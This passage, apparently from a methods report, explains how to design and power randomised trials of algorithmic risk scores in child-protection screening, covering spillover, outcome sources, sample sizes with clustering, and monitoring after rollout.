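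In Colorado, where children had an average of 2.2 reports during the trial, Grimon and Mills randomised by household for this reason. Each household kept its original assignment when it was reported again. Because parents separate and children move between homes, the researchers attached the assignment to the mother.

Randomising by team and day is still a good way to measure what happens during a meeting, such as how long the team talks or whether it investigates. Returning families matter much less for these outcomes, because the team decides before a family's next report arrives.

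### Reviewers who see some scores and not others

Household randomisation leaves another problem, because the same workers see the score for some families and not for others. If they apply what they learn from scored cases to the control group, the trial will underestimate the score's benefit.

Grimon and Mills looked for signs of this in Colorado. Decisions and outcomes for control children did not clearly change on days when teams saw the score for more of the other families, but the estimates were imprecise. The reduction in harm was similar across the first three quarters of the sample, which suggests little learning. The reduction disappeared in the last quarter, perhaps because there was less time for those children's hospital visits to appear in the data.

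Raji and Liu describe three ways in which the design of a trial could change how reviewers respond:

| What reviewers see in the trial | Possible response | Risk for the result |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for only a few cases | They ignore the score and decide every case the old way | The trial understates the effect of a full rollout |
| Fewer flags than after a rollout | They can act on all of them | The trial overstates the effect |
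| More errors than usual | They lose trust in the score | The trial understates what a better model would do |

An agency can work out the second row from its reviewers' capacity. Suppose reviewers can follow up 60 flags a month, and the model would flag 100 cases a month if every case had a score. A trial that shows scores for half of the cases produces about 50 flags a month, and reviewers can follow up all of them. After the rollout, they can follow up only 60 of the 100.

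Raji and Liu assumed these responses, drawing partly on psychology, and explored them in simulations that used data from the Dane County court trial. The simulations show what could go wrong in such a trial, but not how often it does. Imai and colleagues tested whether one case affected the next in the Dane County trial and found no sign of it, but the test may have been too weak to detect a real effect.

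One remedy is to vary the share of cases that come with scores, for example by showing some reviewers scores for a quarter of their cases and others for three-quarters. If the two groups respond to scores differently, the agency has reason to expect responses to change again when reviewers see a score for every case.

### Effects that change with use

Trials usually report one average effect, but reviewers may use a score differently after six months than they did at first. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, more than half of them in medicine, and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. They propose giving some reviewers the score throughout, giving others no score, and having the rest start or stop receiving it at staggered times.

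Here are invented results from the sixth month of such a trial:

| Reviewers | True cases missed |
|---|---|
| Never had the score | 10% |
| Saw it for the first time this month | 8% |
| Had it from the start | 7% |
| Had it until this month, then lost it | 11% |

The immediate effect is a fall of 2 percentage points (from 10 to 8), followed by a further fall of 1 point (from 8 to 7) as reviewers get used to the score. An agency that wants to know the effect of a full rollout after six months needs the total fall of 3 points. In the last row, reviewers who lose the score miss more cases than those who never had it. Their own skills may have faded, so the agency should plan for days when the software fails.

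Whether these effects are positive or negative can also suggest what to fix. If the score helps at first but the benefit disappears with use, reviewers may be tiring of alerts, and the agency could try a higher threshold. If the score hurts at first but helps later, better training might avoid the early harm.

This design needs many reviewers and assumes that they don't influence one another. Neither condition is easy to meet in child protection. The Colorado county had about 170 workers, but they decided in teams whose members changed from day to day, so a worker without the score would often have made decisions with one who had used it for months. A county could keep its teams fixed during the trial or assign whole offices to work with the score or without it, but it would then have far fewer units to compare.

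### Outcomes from the agency and from outside

An agency's own records are the most readily available source of outcomes and the easiest to misread. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, judged the accuracy of Allegheny's screening partly from such records. They counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the agency took further action, and a decision to close as accurate if nobody reported the child again within two months.

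Further action depends on the agency's budget and policies as well as on the child's needs. The county's 2024 review shows that measures based on further action can be unstable. A draft by Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the county opened cases for a larger share of investigated reports after it introduced the tool, while the county's 2023 evaluation, described earlier, found a decrease. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services calls the effect inconclusive.

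Later reports are a little more independent because people outside the agency make them, but they depend on who is watching the child. In Colorado, reports from police fell by 12.5 percent when teams had the score (p = 0.20), and reports from education staff rose by 7.6 percent (p = 0.47). Both changes could easily be due to chance. Grimon and Mills give more weight to police reports because investigators confirm more of them.

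Hospital records have the advantage that screeners don't create them. However, only 43 percent of the Colorado children had any hospital visit after the report, and doctors rarely record maltreatment as a diagnosis. Neglect that leaves no injury may never appear in the records. The agency can also affect what the records show, since an investigator may send a child to a doctor, and foster parents may seek care more readily than the child's own parents did.

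A trial should therefore use both kinds of record, and its researchers should choose the main outcome before they see any results. If hospital injuries and later reports both fall, the score has probably helped. If only later reports fall, the researchers need to check whether placements explain the drop.

### How many cases a trial needs

Power is the chance that a trial detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Suppose 10 percent of children suffer a serious injury without the score, and the agency wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall to 8.5 percent at the 5 percent significance level. The number of cases needed in each arm is

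n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.10 and p₂ = 0.085, this gives about 5,850.

The formula assumes that each child's outcome is independent of the others'. Siblings share a home and a decision, so a second child from the same household adds less information. If households have *m* children on average and the correlation between siblings' outcomes is *r*, the trial needs more cases by a factor of

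1 + (m − 1) × r

Grimon and Mills assumed an average of two children per household and a correlation of 0.4, which gives a factor of 1.4 and raises the number to about 8,200 per arm. They also allowed for unequal household sizes, which raises the factor to about 1.65 and the number to about 9,700.

| Change to detect | Cases per arm | With a clustering factor of 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 8.5% | 5,850 | 8,200 |
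| 10% to 7.5% | 2,000 | 2,800 |
| 2% to 1.7% | 31,700 | 44,300 |

If the two arms were equal in size, the Northampton trial had about 2,380 referrals in each and the Colorado trial about 2,340 children. With the clustering factor of 1.4, a trial of this size can reliably detect a fall in the injury rate from 10 percent to about 7.3 percent, a reduction of more than a quarter. That is a large effect to expect from showing reviewers a score. The third row roughly matches removals in Colorado, which affected 2 percent of the children. Grimon and Mills estimate that their trial had only about a 20 percent chance of detecting a 15 percent change in removals.

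The same problem affects the Colorado harm index. The trial estimated a fall of 0.05 standard deviations with a standard error of 0.025, so it could reliably detect only falls of about 0.07 (2.8 × 0.025) or more. Grimon and Mills report power of 85 percent, but they used the 10 percent significance level and the differences the trial had already observed. Significant estimates from trials with low power tend to exaggerate the true effect, which is another reason to trust the direction of the Colorado result more than its size.

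At the pace of the Colorado trial, enrolling 16,400 children would take about five years. Allegheny replaced the first version of its model after just over two years, so a county running a trial alone could replace its model before the trial ended. Several counties using the same tool could enroll children faster by running one trial together.

A trial can be smaller if its analysis concentrates on the cases where the score is most likely to matter. Suppose the top 15 percent of scores include all the children whom the score helps, and injuries among these children fall from 30 to 20 percent. Across all children, that is the same fall of 1.5 points as before. An analysis of the top group needs only about 290 children per arm, drawn from about 1,950 reports. The clustering factor raises the number of reports to about 2,700 per arm, which is close to the size of the two trials. The researchers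 must choose the group in advance and record scores for the control group without showing them to the teams. Analyzing only the top group would miss any harm to low-scoring children whom teams wrongly left out, so the researchers should still report the result for everyone.

### What to record

| Measure | How to record it | What it helps explain |
|---|---|---|
| Viewing | Log who opened the score and when | Whether reviewers ignored the score or never saw it |
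| Time | Record searching and discussion separately | Whether the score replaced work or added to it |
| Decisions by score band | Store hidden scores for the control group | Which cases the score moved, and in which direction |
| Outcomes | Combine agency records with an outside source | Whether changed decisions helped |
| Disparities | Compare groups within each score band | Whether one group bears more of the errors |

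Access to the tool has no direct effect on a team that never opens it. If Colorado's score made no difference in decisions where teams did not record it, it reduced harm by about 0.07 standard deviations (0.05 / 0.73) in the 73 percent where they did. The reduction across all cases, 0.05, is still the better guide for an agency that plans to make the tool optional.

Measurements of time should cover the whole task, including the searching that the Colorado data left out. An agency that can't randomise also needs good records from before the launch. Haim and Vaithianathan lacked such records when they compared morning and afternoon sessions.

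### Separating the score from its presentation

A trial that compares a score with no score tests everything on the new screen together. An improvement could come from the model's prediction, from a reminder to consider the family's history or from the way the screen displays the result. An agency could separate these by randomly assigning households to four screens and requiring workers to open the page in every case:

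| Screen | Content |
|---|---|
| A | The usual records |
| B | The usual records, plus the number and dates of earlier reports |
| C | The same as B, plus a score from 1 to 20 |
| D | The same as B, plus the same prediction as a probability with the agency's cut-off |

Comparing B with A measures the value of a simple reminder. If C does no better than B, the agency may not need a model. Comparing D with C measures the effect of presentation, because both screens show the same prediction.

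The agency could not realistically enroll four arms of 8,200 children, but it needs far fewer to detect a change in decisions than a change in injuries. To detect a rise in investigations of high-scoring children from 30 to 40 percent, it needs about 350 of these children per arm, or 500 after allowing for clustering. If they make up 15 percent of the caseload, the four arms would need about 13,300 children in total, which would take four years in a county the size of the one in Colorado. It would be more realistic to compare all four screens on past cases first, where the agency can select as many high-scoring families as it likes, and then test the best one against screen A in the rollout.

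Even this would not show how far reviewers follow the particular number they see. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in selective college admissions, separates the effect of the particular number from the effect of seeing any number at all. It varies which of two equally defensible algorithmic inputs the reviewer sees, while the applicant, the reviewer and the setting stay the same. A child protection agency could do something similar by training two models of equal accuracy on different samples of past cases. If one gave a family a 12 and the other a 17, the software would pick one at random to display.

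If teams investigate more often when they see the 17, the number itself is influencing them. If they decide the same way with either score, any benefit probably comes from being reminded of the history. The method treats no family worse than ordinary use of either model would. The agency would also learn how many families get a different result because of an arbitrary choice during training.

### Monitoring after the rollout

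Once every reviewer has the score, the agency loses its comparison group. A viewing log can't replace that group, because teams may consult a score more often even as it influences their decisions less, as seems to have happened in the western county.

The agency can keep a comparison group by continuing to hide the score for a small random share of households. In a county with 275 new children a month, hiding it for 5 percent leaves about 165 children a year without a score. That is enough to detect a change of about 12 percentage points in the share investigated, but far too few to measure a change in injuries. A larger share would make smaller changes detectable, but hiding the score for more families is harder to defend if the rollout showed that it helps.

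Routine checks can cover some of the gap. Staff can recalculate a sample of scores from the original records each month, and compare the time reviewers spend and the decisions they make in each score band with the trial figures. If the share of high-scoring reports closed by reviewers doubles within a year, someone should read those files to find out why. A new threshold or a retrained model changes the cases reviewers see, so it should go through silent running and at least a short trial of the screen before it replaces the old one.
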